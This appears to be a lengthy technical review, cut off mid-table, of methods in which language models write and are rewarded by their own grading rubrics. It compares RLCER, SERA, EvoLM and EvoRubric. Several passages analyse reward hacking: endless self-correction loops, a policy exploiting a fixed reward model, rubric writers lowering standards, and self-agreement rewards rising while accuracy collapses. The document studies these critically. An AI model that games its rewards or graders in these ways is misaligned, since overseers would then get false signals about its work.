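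Eight solutions are too few for a reliable test. When four are correct and four are wrong, the smallest possible positive correlation is about 0.26, so a criterion passes whenever more correct solutions than wrong ones meet it, even by a margin of one. If a coin toss decided whether each solution met a criterion, that criterion would still pass 36% of the time. The policy writes between 40 and 120 criteria for each problem, so many that are unrelated to correctness could pass.

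Over many problems, this luck should average out of the writer's reward, because a worthless criterion passes less often than a good one. More verdicts would also help. *RAR^2* (2026) points out that a single round of judging may not separate real differences between answers from the judge's inconsistency. Its method collects several verdicts on each criterion, estimates how reliable they are and drops the unreliable criteria.

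Another way to reduce the noise is to learn from many prompts at once. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, train a network to predict from a criterion's text how hard it is to meet and how sharply it separates good answers from poor ones. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the method raised the average share of criteria met by 1.7 points over ordinary GRPO. But predicting sharpness added almost nothing. The method scored 79.5 at predicting held-out verdicts, where 50 is chance, and 79.4 when it treated all criteria as equally sharp. It may be hard to tell from a criterion's wording how sharply it separates good answers from poor ones.

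### What RLCER gained

Sheng and colleagues compared RLCER with training on final answers alone, from the same starting point. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over 16 attempts per question.

| Test | 4B, answers only | 4B, RLCER | 8B, answers only | 8B, RLCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 29.4 | 29.4 | 34.8 | 37.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 30.2 | 30.6 | 32.5 | 33.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 79.5 | 81.9 | 84.5 | 86.4 |
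| GPQA-Diamond | 44.2 | 44.9 | 46.6 | 48.8 |
| SuperGPQA, engineering | 39.8 | 40.2 | 42.9 | 45.0 |
| SuperGPQA, medicine | 28.5 | 31.6 | 38.3 | 36.5 |
| SuperGPQA, science | 42.9 | 41.8 | 48.8 | 50.3 |
| Average | 42.1 | 42.9 | 46.9 | 48.3 |

RLCER did better in 11 of the 14 comparisons, but the average gains are only 0.9 and 1.3 points. The largest gain for the 8B model, on AIME 2024, is 13 more correct answers out of 480. The paper gives no error bars, so the overall pattern of gains is more convincing than any single result.

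To see what the validity reward contributed, Sheng and colleagues trained another 8B model whose rubric writer earned a reward only for correct formatting. The full method gradually overtook this version on mathematics, though both beat training on answers alone. The average correlation between meeting the criteria and getting the right answer rose during training with the validity reward but stayed flat without it.

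The reasoning scores fell with the validity reward and rose without it. Accuracy improved while the scores fell, which suggests that the criteria became harder. The rise in the run without the reward could mean better reasoning, easier criteria or both.

A higher correlation isn't always better, though. A criterion such as "concludes that there are 149 years" would have a correlation of 1 and earn the writer full credit, but it would only repeat the reward for a correct answer. Useful criteria measure something about the reasoning that the final answer doesn't show, and the validity reward has no term for that.

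### The run "without outcome rewards"

In another experiment, Sheng and colleagues trained the policy on its reasoning scores alone, without the +1 or −1 for the final answer. Accuracy on AMC 2023 and AIME 2025 still improved. With random rewards between 0 and 1, accuracy did not improve, and it dropped suddenly after about 200 steps. They conclude that self-written rubrics provide a meaningful training signal even without outcome rewards.

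But this run still used the correct answers, because only criteria that pass the validity test count towards the reasoning score.

Even meaningless criteria might have produced an improvement. With four correct and four wrong solutions, the coin-toss criteria that pass the test are those that more correct than wrong solutions happened to meet. On average, a correct solution meets a surviving criterion 69% of the time and a wrong one 31% of the time. A single such criterion predicts correctness poorly, but the average of several dozen independent ones would separate correct from wrong solutions almost perfectly. The policy would in effect be learning from the answer key, through criteria that contain no information about reasoning.

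The rising correlation in the main run suggests that many real criteria track correctness, unlike coin tosses. Random rewards are still the wrong comparison because they contain no information about the answers. A better test would choose the valid criteria using one group of eight solutions and use them to score a different group.

### Learning from repeated attempts at a subtask

Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents (SERA), an October 2026 method from Lyu and colleagues, avoids this problem by using checked results only to train the rubric writer. The agent grades its subtasks against its own rubrics, and those scores alone serve as the rewards.

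Lyu and colleagues choose not to reward the rubric writer for success on the whole task, even though the environment already checks it, because they worry that a writer and a solver with shared weights would adapt to each other. They didn't test this, but it is plausible. Success on the task would reward every rubric written along the way, including any lenient ones, which would then reward sloppy work on their subtasks.

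They get a more specific signal by copying the environment at the moment the agent hands over a subtask. The policy attempts that subtask eight times under the same rubric. One attempt continues the real task, and the other seven exist only to train the rubric writer. An outside check labels each attempt a success or a failure, and the rubric should score every success above every failure:

loss = average over success–failure pairs of max(0, δ − s₊ + s₋)

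Here s₊ is the rubric's score for the success, s₋ is its score for the failure, and δ is the margin by which s₊ should exceed s₋. The writer's reward is the negative of the loss.

With δ = 0.2, the loss is zero if the success scores 0.9 and the failure 0.4. If they score 0.6 and 0.7, the loss is 0.3. An easy rubric that gives both a perfect 1.0 has a loss of 0.2, which penalizes the writer even though the scores are high. When all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the method skips that subtask because there are no pairs to compare.

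The experiments used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in two games. In TextCraft-Synth the agent crafts items from recipes, and a program can check each subtask. In TextWorld-Sync several copies of the agent cook in a shared world, and an outside language model has to judge the subtasks. A program checks the final result in both. Leaving out SERA's separate reward for dividing up tasks well, the success rates were:

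| Reward for subtasks | Rubric writer trained? | TextCraft-Synth | TextWorld-Sync |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside check | no | 68.9% | 51.9% |
| Outside check | yes | 72.5% | 45.6% |
| Agent's own rubric | no | 72.3% | 51.1% |
| Agent's own rubric | yes | 74.8% | 60.3% |

Among agents rewarded by their own rubrics, training the rubric writer added 2.6 points in TextCraft-Synth and 9.2 in TextWorld-Sync. The TextWorld-Sync gain is far larger than the variation between the three runs of each setting. The TextCraft-Synth gain is less certain because the trained version had a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Adding the reward for dividing up tasks brought the TextWorld-Sync score to 65.1% and left the TextCraft-Synth score about the same.

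Lyu and colleagues think that learning to judge subtasks makes the policy better at solving them, because the same weights do both. But in TextWorld-Sync, training the rubric writer without using its rubrics as rewards lowered success by 6 points (second row of the table), which is some evidence against this idea. Better rewards are a simpler explanation for the gains, although the TextCraft-Synth results leave some room for Lyu and colleagues' explanation.

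The rubric writer's reward also matters. When Lyu and colleagues added a reward for spreading out the scores within a group of attempts, success in TextCraft-Synth fell from 74.8% to 65.8%. Spread stays the same if a rubric ranks the attempts in exactly the wrong order, and a rubric can increase it by giving different scores to equally bad failures.

*Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) gives an example of the same weakness. The policy's base model wrote criteria for deciding whether a text was humorous, and the method dropped criteria only when their scores varied too little. The model copied two of its criteria word for word but reversed their signs, and the method could have kept both versions. Comparing each version's scores with the correct labels would have shown which sign was correct.

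In TextWorld-Sync, the "verified" result of a subtask is the judgment of an outside model. Those judgments were good enough to produce the largest gain in the study, and training with them took 43,700 calls to the outside model, compared with 147,800 when it rewarded every subtask directly. But judging whether an agent has fetched and chopped an ingredient is much easier than judging an essay.

### Criteria that reward side effects

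A criterion can predict correct answers without describing what makes them correct. In Sheng and colleagues' example about years, the policy answered 131 instead of 149. The rubric it wrote after reading this solution penalises listing years by hand instead of using a formula, and Sheng and colleagues say the listing caused the mistake.

The lists are correct but incomplete. For the digits 0 to 3 and 1 to 4, the solution counted only the years that start with 2. It missed 18 years that start with 3 or 4, which account for the entire shortfall. None of the five criteria mentions this error. A solution that used the formula but forgot the same first digits would be wrong but avoid the penalty. The criterion could still pass the validity test if careful solutions happen to use formulas more often.

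In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) found that for most of the ten reasoning models they studied, shorter solutions and those with less re-checking were more often correct than other solutions to the same question. A criterion such as "avoids repeated checking" could therefore be valid. But re-checking may be a side effect of being stuck, and rewarding a model for checking less won't get it unstuck.

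A correlation across eight solutions can't show whether a feature of the reasoning causes mistakes or is only a symptom of them. Testing this requires changing the reasoning and seeing what happens. Feng and colleagues cut abandoned lines of argument out of wrong solutions and let the models continue from there. The success rate rose by 8 to 14 points, so the dead ends themselves seem to do some harm.

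Training can also exaggerate a trait that was useful in moderation. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 wrote criteria by comparing its own correct and flawed solutions to mathematics problems, and some of these criteria gave credit for checking the result. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on total rubric scores averaged 69.0% accuracy, slightly above the 67.3% from DAPO, which used only final answers. But on AIME 2025, its self-correcting phrases rose from about one per solution to 25, and 48% of its solutions got stuck in some kind of loop. The looping solutions were right 24% of the time, compared with 53% for the rest.

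Xie and colleagues call this reward hacking. By their broad definition, the untrained model looped even more often, in 57% of solutions, so training didn't create the looping, though it does seem to have created the endless self-correction. RLCER has some protection against this because it tests new criteria on the policy's current solutions. Once extra checking no longer correlates with correct answers, criteria that reward it should start to fail the test.

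The final answer is also a rough measure of reasoning. Xie and colleagues examined 1,000 solutions and found that 18% of the steps were wrong in those with correct answers, while half of the steps were right in those with wrong answers. If only the final answer counts, a criterion that catches a real mistake will look useless when the mistake doesn't change the answer.

A checked result may not constrain the wording of a rubric at all. *ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write and score three criteria for each step of a search agent's work. The scores for all the steps must add up to the final result, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The gradient from this requirement adjusts the scores but doesn't reach the text of the criteria. Tian and colleagues warn that the text could decay into meaningless tokens that happen to give convenient scores, so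 they penalise the model for moving away from its starting language. The text does seem to help, since removing it lowered accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, from 42.8% to 39.8% with one base model and from 36.4% to 35.2% with another.

### Does the skill transfer to open-ended work?

RLCER and SERA work on tasks where a developer could train on checked results alone. Rubrics can still help there, because checking a final answer doesn't show which steps were good. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes a study in which combining checked rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone. That supports training on both kinds of task, but it doesn't show that a model can learn to write criteria on one kind and use the skill on the other.

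Sheng and colleagues say they don't know whether their method works without checkable answers. Training on mathematics improved the policy's reasoning in other subjects, as measured by GPQA and SuperGPQA, but those questions also have correct answers, and the tests measured the policy's solutions, not its rubrics.

A rubric writer that has learned from mathematics to look for differences between good and bad solutions, instead of listing generic virtues, might do the same for medical advice. But RLCER's prompt mostly covers the reasoning process, such as planning, checking, clarity and focus. A rubric for the rice question needs a fact about a toxin, which practice on mathematics won't supply. In Yu and colleagues' self-only run, the rubrics' improvement on mathematics didn't carry over to factuality or safety, although that run rewarded the writer for high scores.

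Human preferences can replace correct answers in open-ended work, as in Kawabata and Sugawara's method, but then people have to supply the labels. If skill at writing rubrics transferred from mathematics to open-ended work, a developer could train the rubric writer on mathematics and avoid most of that labeling. A fairly simple test would be to have the same model write rubrics for HealthBench questions before and after RLCER training, and compare both sets with the physicians' criteria. No one seems to have published such a test.

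## Can a rubric writer be trained without outside labels?

Two methods from May 2026 train a model to write rubrics without human preferences, correct answers or reference rubrics. Each relies instead on an assumption about the model's own output, and both assumptions can fail. EvoLM assumes that the policy's newer answers are better than its older ones. EvoRubric assumes that a rubric is more reliable when the model's other rubrics for the same prompt score the answers similarly. A policy trained with EvoLM's trained rubrics scored 1.8 points higher than one trained with untrained rubrics, and the whole gain came from two coding tests. EvoRubric gained 5.6 points on medical questions, with a much larger model marking the answers.

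Neither EvoLM nor EvoRubric rewards the rubric writer for high scores. *DecoEvo*, which improves a model's written instructions instead of its weights, also avoids this, because "apparent progress can come from making the rubric easier to satisfy". EvoLM and EvoRubric don't need tasks with a correct answer, unlike the method of Sheng and colleagues, which tests criteria against checked answers.

### How EvoLM rewards a rubric

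In *EvoLM*, one Qwen3-8B model is both the policy and the rubric writer, and training alternates between the two jobs every 50 steps. In a policy phase, the model writes one rubric and eight answers for each prompt. A frozen judge with 1.7 billion parameters uses the rubric to score each answer from 0 to 1, and GRPO updates the policy using those scores. All eight answers share the rubric, so an easy rubric raises all their scores and gives none of them an advantage over the others.

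In a rubric phase, the method already has two answers to the prompt, a preferred one and a dispreferred one. The model writes several rubrics without seeing either answer. The judge scores both answers under each rubric, and the rubric earns

reward = 0.7 × (score of preferred answer − score of dispreferred answer) + 0.3 × format

where format is 1 if a program can read the rubric and 0 if it can't.

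Suppose the preferred answer about the rice is A, which says to throw it out. The original rubric with four weighted criteria scores A at 0.9 and B at 0.2, so its reward is 0.7 × (0.9 − 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.79. The easy rubric, which both answers meet in full, gets only the 0.3 for its format. If the method had labelled B as the preferred answer, the original rubric's reward would be −0.19, and the writer would learn to avoid criteria like these.

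The researchers derive the reward by treating the rubric as a hidden explanation for a preference. Under a rubric r, the probability that the preferred answer wins is

p(preferred answer wins | r) = σ(s⁺ − s⁻)

where s⁺ and s⁻ are the judge's scores for the two answers and σ is the logistic function. Training looks for rubrics that make the recorded preference likely while staying close to what the starting model would write. In practice they replaced the logarithm of this probability with the plain difference in scores. The derivation takes the preference as given. If it is wrong, the same procedure finds the rubrics that best explain the mistake.

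### Three sources of pairs

EvoLM has three ways to produce a preferred and a dispreferred answer. The main one, temporal contrast, pairs a current answer with one the policy gave to the same prompt 20 to 100 policy steps earlier. The current answer counts as the preferred one because the policy is supposed to be improving.

A second way is to have the model read its own answer, guess the question, and answer the guessed question. The new answer becomes the dispreferred one. Given answer A, for example, the model might guess "Is rice safe to eat after a night on the counter?" and miss the original question's 50-word limit. Its new answer could run to 200 words, and a criterion about length would tell the two apart. But if the guess is exactly right, the two answers should be equally good and the label is arbitrary.

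The third way is to write one answer with a rubric in the prompt and one without, and prefer the first. This is circular in a different way, because the rubric in the prompt comes from the writer being trained. New rubrics that resemble it will tend to score the preferred answer higher, whether or not following the rubric made that answer better. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, 2026) uses only pairs of this kind, but screens each proposed rubric before adding it and rejects those that don't separate the answers, are too specific or only concern style.

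The paper is inconsistent about which pairs its main run used. Its method section describes a default that mixes all three kinds at random, but according to an appendix, the main run used temporal contrast. The results support the appendix, because the main run's scores are identical to the temporal-contrast run's on every benchmark (average 69.3), while the run that mixed all three kinds averaged 67.8. So the main result depends on newer answers being better than older ones.

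### What EvoLM gained

The researchers trained the same policy with rubrics from different sources, using the same small judge each time, then tested it on twelve benchmarks. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ test coding, and only AlpacaEval tests open-ended answers.

| Source of the rubrics | All twelve | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | Other ten | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained writer | 67.5 | 73.7 | 58.4 | 67.8 | 45.9 |
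| GPT-4.1 | 66.7 | 58.7 | 65.1 | 67.7 | 45.5 |
| Writer trained first, then frozen | 68.3 | 80.2 | 67.7 | 67.2 | 35.1 |
| EvoLM | 69.3 | 86.2 | 68.5 | 67.7 | 42.2 |

EvoLM has the best average score, but outside the two coding tests it matches GPT-4.1's rubrics and scores slightly below the untrained writer's. On AlpacaEval, the test closest to what rubrics are meant for, it scored 3 to 4 points below both.

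Even the coding gain is hard to interpret, because the comparison doesn't include Qwen3-8B's score before training. Training with EvoLM's rubrics may have improved the policy's coding, or it may have damaged the policy's existing skill less than training with the other rubrics did.

The coding scores also vary a lot between similar runs. Across EvoLM's variants, HumanEval+ ranges from about 72 to 89, and the researchers ran each setting once. The chosen settings gave the highest average in every comparison of schedules, pair sources, judge sizes and time gaps. If the researchers picked them for that reason, some of the lead is luck. The fifteen variants that changed one of these settings averaged 68.2, which is 0.7 above the untrained writer, compared with 1.8 for the chosen settings.

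Rewording the instructions to the rubric writer had as large an effect as training it. Two runs that differed only in that prompt averaged 67.6 and 69.5. The second run also had no format reward, and by the end only 23% of its rubrics followed the required format, yet its policy did slightly better than the main one. The researchers consider the format reward essential. It clearly keeps the rubrics readable, but this run gives no evidence that the policy needs it.

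Another version of the paper, *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, gives the writer a reward of 1 for a correct ranking and 0 for a wrong one. With a judge of only 0.6 billion parameters, it reports an average of 70.0, while the version with the score margin reports 67.9. The paper presents results like these as a sign that the rubric's content matters more than the judge's ability. But the results would look much the same if the quality of the reward had little effect on the average.

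### Better rubrics for a small judge

The evidence that training improved the rubrics themselves is clearer. On RewardBench 2, the 1.7-billion-parameter judge picked the best of several answers 46.0% of the time with EvoLM's rubrics, 36.6% with GPT-4.1's, and 26.2% with the untrained writer's. The abstract's claim of a 25.7% improvement over GPT-4.1 is relative, and the absolute difference is 9.4 percentage points.

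This is consistent with the argument that a judge gains no information from its own rubric. The writer here is almost five times the size of the judge, so its rubrics can contain information that the judge lacks.

The trained rubrics also helped some judges that had no part in the training. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 39.7% with untrained rubrics to 62.4% with trained ones. An OLMo judge gained 3.4 points, while a Mistral judge lost 1.4 points but gained 11 on JudgeBench. The paper has no figures for these judges without any rubric, a baseline that was harder to beat than untrained rubrics in several of the earlier studies.

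High accuracy of this kind does not reliably predict how useful a grader will be in training. Skywork-RM-V2, a reward model trained on human preferences that gives each answer a single number, was right 86.4% of the time on RewardBench 2. The policy trained on its scores averaged 59.7, almost 10 points below EvoLM's. The researchers suspect that the policy learned to exploit the reward model's fixed standards.

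To test whether the rubrics work only for the policy they were trained with, the researchers froze the writer and used it to train two other policies. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy averaged 65.2, compared with 64.4 with GPT-4.1's rubrics, and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 46.9, compared with 45.7. Llama did worse than with GPT-4.1's rubrics on both coding tests but better on general knowledge and school mathematics, so the small gains don't come from the same tests each time. The whole method was less successful when run on other models. OLMo-3-7B reached 64.0, compared with 63.9 with an untrained writer.

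The comparison with expert rubrics is the best evidence that EvoLM learned something beyond its own tendencies. The researchers took pairs of answers to HealthBench and ResearchQA questions, ranked each pair using experts' criteria, and checked how often each set of model-written criteria gave the same ranking.

| Rubric writer | HealthBench | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| EvoLM | 58.4% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 53.0% | 57.2% |
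| GPT-4.1 | 52.5% | 51.0% |

Guessing would score about 50%, so none of these figures is high. GPT-4.1 presumably has at least as much medical knowledge as an 8-billion-parameter model, so its rubrics more likely scored lower because the small judge that applied all the rubrics couldn't use its criteria well, while EvoLM had learned to write for that judge.

### Criteria that contain the answer

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. The untrained writer produced five equally weighted criteria, such as "Correctly calculates the maximum area", so the judge had to solve the problem itself. The trained writer gave 80% of the weight to a criterion that states the correct area, 144, so the judge only had to look for that number.

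Over the main run, the share of criteria that contain a specific value rose from 6.9% at step 100 to 19.3% at step 1,000. The share that are just short labels, such as "Keyword Frequency", fell from 23.5% to 0.3%, and the average criterion nearly doubled in length. Criteria also became more specific on prompts without a single right answer. For a user who feels constant dread, an early criterion required "meaningful insights" into causes or coping strategies, while a late one included grounding techniques, self-compassion and professional help.

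The writer's instructions already contain most of this strategy, which the paper presents as the writer's discovery. According to the prompt, the most important criterion for a question with a short answer should be that "the answer is equivalent to XXX", with a very high weight "such as 0.8". By step 100, the rubric for the rectangle problem contained 144 at a weight of 0.8. Training still seems to have made the writer follow this advice more often and more fully.

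A rubric like this is an answer key written by the model being graded. It makes a weak judge reliable if it is correct, but if it contains errors, the judge will mark correct answers down just as reliably.

### Are newer answers better?

Temporal contrast rewards the writer for describing how the policy has changed. For a rubric with a single yes-or-no criterion, the average margin is

share of newer answers that meet it − share of older answers that meet it

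so the most profitable criteria are those that answers have recently begun to meet. Suppose that over 60 steps the share of answers to the rice question that end with a storage tip rises from 30% to 60%, while the share that say to throw the rice out stays at 50%. A criterion about the tip earns an average margin of 0.3 and the safety criterion earns nothing. In the next policy phase, rubrics that stress storage tips push the policy further in the same direction.

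This loop reinforces the change already under way in the policy, whether it is improving or becoming wordier or more flattering, because the reward doesn't distinguish between these. The effect limits itself, since once nearly all answers, old and new, contain the tip, the margin disappears and the writer has to find something else.

The key number is therefore how often the newer answer is better, and the paper doesn't report it. Two indirect results suggest that the labels are noisy. When *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* reran EvoLM's schedule, the policy's average on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 between steps 500 and 1,000, so answers from that stretch can't have differed much in the abilities those benchmarks test. If newer answers were steadily better, pairs further apart in time should also have more reliable labels, but in EvoLM's own tests the average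 changed little with the gap. It was 68.6 for gaps of 5 to 20 steps, 69.3 for 20 to 100, and 68.9 for 100 to 300.

Changing the source of the pairs made little difference either.

| Source of pairs | Policy average | Judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Newer against older answers | 69.3 | 46.0 |
| Guessed question | 68.6 | 48.1 |
| Answer written with a rubric | 68.6 | 48.4 |
| Guessed question and rubric | 68.9 | 45.6 |
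| All three | 67.8 | 49.3 |

The method works about as well when it doesn't assume that the policy improves over time, which is mildly reassuring. But the other sources have their own unverified assumptions, and the differences are too small to show which is most accurate. Having people blindly compare a few hundred pairs would be more informative than another training run.

Sharing weights between the policy and the writer could also create authorship bias. The researchers tested this by training the two as separate 8-billion-parameter models. Judging accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 46.0% to 48.4%, which they took as a sign of mild bias in the shared model, but the policy's average was 69.3 either way. The evidence for this bias is weak, because changing how often training alternates between the two jobs moved the accuracy by up to 4 points, more than the 2.4 points gained by separating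 the models.

### How EvoRubric rewards a rubric

EvoRubric, from Guan and colleagues, uses no preferred answer. For each prompt, the policy writes eight answers, then reads them and writes four separate rubrics of up to ten criteria each. A frozen copy of the policy from before training checks every criterion and rejects those with any of six faults. For medical prompts, the faults include factual errors, requirements that nobody could check, and advice so general that it fits any question. GPT-OSS-120B, the outside judge, then grades all eight answers against the remaining criteria.

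Leaving out some penalties for long or repetitive lists, a rubric earns

reward = v + v × d + v × max(0, ρ)

where v is the share of its criteria that pass the check, and d is the share of those that separate the answers, meaning that the answers don't all get the same mark. The last term measures agreement. The method averages the marks that this rubric gives each of the eight answers, does the same for the other three rubrics together, and calculates the correlation ρ between the two lists. A rubric whose criteria all pass and all separate the answers, and which agrees perfectly with the others, earns 3.

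The policy's reward comes from three sets of criteria. The starting model writes the first set before training, and that set stays fixed. The second is a store of up to ten criteria per prompt from earlier rounds. The third is the current rubrics, which are used only if their correlation with the others is above 0.2. After each round, the criteria from the rubric with the highest agreement can be added to the store.

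Reading the answers lets the rubric writer include details it might otherwise miss. In one example, a user asks how to store insulin, and the fixed criteria include a general limit of 28 days at room temperature. One of the policy's answers gave a limit of 56 days for a particular long-acting insulin, so the writer added a criterion that rewards precise durations for each type. A fact that the model recalls in only one of eight answers can therefore become a criterion for grading the other seven, and so can a mistake if the check misses it.

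### What EvoRubric gained

On 500 held-out HealthBench questions, an 8-billion-parameter policy reached these scores with different rubric writers:

| Rubric writer during training | HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Frozen model of the same size | 39.53 |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.25 |
| The policy itself, trained to write rubrics | 45.13 |

The trained rubric writer beat a much stronger model that wasn't trained to write rubrics, and it saved about $186 in GPT-4.1 fees per run. The physicians' criteria weren't part of the reward, so the gain reflects more than better agreement with the model's own standards. The policy scored 41.6 without a reward for rubric quality, so that reward seems to account for about 3.5 of the 5.6 points between the first row and the last.

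An earlier version of the paper reports higher scores throughout but a similar gap between the frozen and the trained writer. It also reports results with each part of the method removed in turn. LLMEval-Med is in Chinese, while the training prompts were in English.

| Version of the method | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 54.0 | 70.8 |
| Without the check on criteria | 52.4 | 65.8 |
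| Without the store of old criteria | 52.3 | 69.4 |
| Without the reward for agreement | 51.8 | 70.2 |
| Without the reward and filter for separation | 48.8 | 70.1 |
| Frozen writer of the same size | 48.8 | 67.3 |
| Fixed rubrics from the untrained model | 47.3 | 69.3 |
| No training | 42.2 | 68.1 |

Separation matters most on HealthBench, where removing it lowers the score as much as freezing the writer does. Agreement adds about 2 points there, and the check on criteria seems to add little. Without that check, however, the policy ends up worse than the untrained model on LLMEval-Med. Guan and colleagues attribute this to factually wrong criteria, which is plausible because LLMEval-Med is strict about medical facts.

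In the earlier version, a policy trained on the physicians' own criteria for the training questions scored 51.8, and adding EvoRubric to those criteria raised the score to 52.8. Surprisingly, starting from the model's own criteria gave a higher score, 54.0. Guan and colleagues suggest that self-written criteria suit the way the model learns. That may be right, but a lead of about one point on 500 questions is weak evidence that a model can write better training criteria than physicians.

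### Why agreement isn't correctness

Agreement is good evidence when the parties make independent mistakes. If four doctors who haven't spoken to each other give the same advice about the rice, the advice is probably sound. EvoRubric's four rubrics come from the same weights and the same eight answers, so they can easily share a mistake.

Suppose four of the answers say to throw the rice out and four say to reheat it. Three rubrics reward reheating and one rewards throwing it out. All the criteria pass the check and separate the answers. Each of the three wrong rubrics has a correlation of +1 with the average of the other three rubrics, because two of those three also reward reheating. The correct rubric has a correlation of −1.

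| Rubric | v | v × d | v × max(0, ρ) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three that reward reheating | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | +0.6 |
| The one that rewards throwing the rice out | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1.7 |

GRPO makes the correct rubric less likely. The method also leaves that rubric out of the policy's reward because its correlation is below 0.2, and a wrong rubric enters the store. The large judge can't prevent this, because it only checks whether an answer tells the user to reheat the rice, which it does correctly.

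Guan and colleagues acknowledge that consensus doesn't establish correctness, and their own audit supports this. Three annotators with experience of medical rubrics examined the stored criteria for 20 prompts after each of the four passes through the training data. Without the check, the share of invalid criteria rose from 12.1% after the first pass to 39.1% (75 of 192) after the last, even though that run still rewarded agreement and only the rubric that agreed best with the others could add to the store.

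*GenRubric* (2026) uses agreement in a different way, on prompts without labels. It has the model answer a prompt guided by one rubric, then scores the answer with other rubrics for the same prompt. The first rubric does well if the answer also satisfies the others, which rewards it for covering everything they cover. But if none of the rubrics mentions the toxin, leaving it out doesn't lower an answer's score. This kind of signal can fail badly without a good filter. Pu and colleagues studied a self-agreement reward that climbed towards its maximum while accuracy collapsed.

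### What the check catches

With the check in place, 8 of the 157 stored criteria (5.1%) were invalid at the end. That is a good result for a model judging criteria written by a trained version of itself. It shows that a model can often recognise a bad criterion even though it would write one, perhaps because the check tests for specific faults.

However, the check agreed with the annotators only 78.5% of the time. The share of invalid criteria rose throughout training, from 1.1% to 5.1%, and factual errors were the most common problem at the end. Guan and colleagues note that some invalid criteria stay in the store. The writer may be learning which mistakes the frozen model misses, since it is rewarded for every criterion that passes. Four passes through the data are too few to show whether the share of invalid criteria would level off.

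Valid criteria aren't always useful, either. Of the 157 criteria, 118 were valid, different from each other and absent from the fixed rubric. Most of the other 39 were valid but repeated another criterion or something in the fixed rubric.

### What people thought of the answers

The same three annotators compared the final answers to 50 medical prompts without knowing which policy had written them. Leaving out ties, they preferred EvoRubric's answers overall in 60.0% of comparisons with the frozen-writer policy and 55.8% of those with the policy trained on GPT-4.1's rubrics. The second figure must come from 24 wins and 19 losses, and neither result is statistically distinguishable from an even split.

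EvoRubric's clearest advantages were in conciseness and relevance. Both rival policies won more often on completeness, factual correctness was close, and most safety comparisons were ties. The gains people noticed were therefore mainly in how the answers were written. This makes EvoRubric's higher HealthBench scores surprising, because physicians' criteria often award points for including a particular piece of advice, and more complete answers should meet more of those criteria. With only 50 prompts, chance could explain the mismatch.

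### What still comes from outside

Neither method needs labels, but both have other help.

| | EvoLM | EvoRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | about 271,000, from a public collection | 3,000 HealthBench questions for the medical runs |
| Judge | frozen, 1.7 billion parameters | frozen, 120 billion parameters |
| Check on criteria | a program checks the format | the starting model checks for six faults |
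| Instructions written by people | where to put the expected answer and how much weight to give it | what counts as a fault, with separate lists for medicine and for writing and science |
| Stand-in for a label | which answer is newer | agreement among four rubrics |

The instructions give the models some of their knowledge of how to write rubrics. EvoLM's model got its habit of putting the answer into the rubric from its prompt, and EvoRubric's list of faults briefly summarizes what its designers know about bad criteria. Providing this help takes little effort, because people write it once rather than for every prompt, but the models didn't work it out themselves.

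The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, is the largest outside contribution to EvoRubric. Guan and colleagues accurately describe their loop as free of large proprietary models, since anyone can download the judge, but it is 15 times the size of the smaller policy. To grade a criterion such as "precise storage durations for different insulin types", the judge needs the correct durations, and its knowledge reaches the policy through the marks. An 8-billion-parameter writer can write a usable criterion by naming the right topic, because the judge supplies the facts.

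If the trained and frozen writers had the same judge, the judge alone can't explain the gap between them. But a trained writer may depend on a judge that can apply its more specialised criteria. EvoLM is the stricter test of what a model can do with its own knowledge, because its judge is smaller than its policy, and its gain was smaller and less certain. Rerunning EvoRubric with the 8-billion-parameter starting model as the judge would show how much of the 5.6 points remains.

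## Why do self-written rubrics stop telling answers apart?

Self-written rubrics usually stop telling answers apart because every answer scores well, not because every answer fails. The model may have started writing easier rubrics, or it may have learned to meet the same standard. Some criteria are also too easy from the start. Most experiments record only that the scores are high and equal, which doesn't show which of these happened.

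### Two causes of the same score

Suppose that, before training, the policy gives eight answers to the rice question, four like A (throw it out) and four like B (reheat it). Their mean score under the original rubric is 0.55.

After training, all eight answers score 1.0, so every advantage is zero. The rubric may be unchanged, with every answer now saying to throw the rice out, explaining the toxin, adding a storage tip and staying within 50 words. Or the answers may be the same as before, but the author now writes the easy rubric that A and B both meet in full.

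Scoring the old answers under the new rubric, and the new answers under the old one, separates the two cases:

| | Old answers, new rubric | New answers, old rubric |
|---|---|---|
| The policy improved | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| The author lowered the standard | 1.0 | 0.55 |

If both happened, both figures rise. The check also needs a reliable judge. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes training in which the reward rose while stronger judges found that the answers met less of the rubric. The training judge gave credit for content that was missing from the answers.

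*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) compared an early and a late version of its rubric on the same 270 conversations with nine OpenAI models, using the same judge. Saturation at the top of the scale rose from 33% under the early version to 56% under the late one, so the rubric must explain the rise. The paper concludes that the later rubric correctly treats the best models as similar. That may be right, but a looser standard could produce the same figures.

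### Ties in a self-training loop

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, an October 2026 paper, presents a method called RACE. Its researchers first reran *EvoLM*'s fixed schedule of alternating 50-step phases. They tested the model on the same 100 prompts at five points:

| Step | Groups with identical scores | Rubrics in a readable format |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 32% | 70% |
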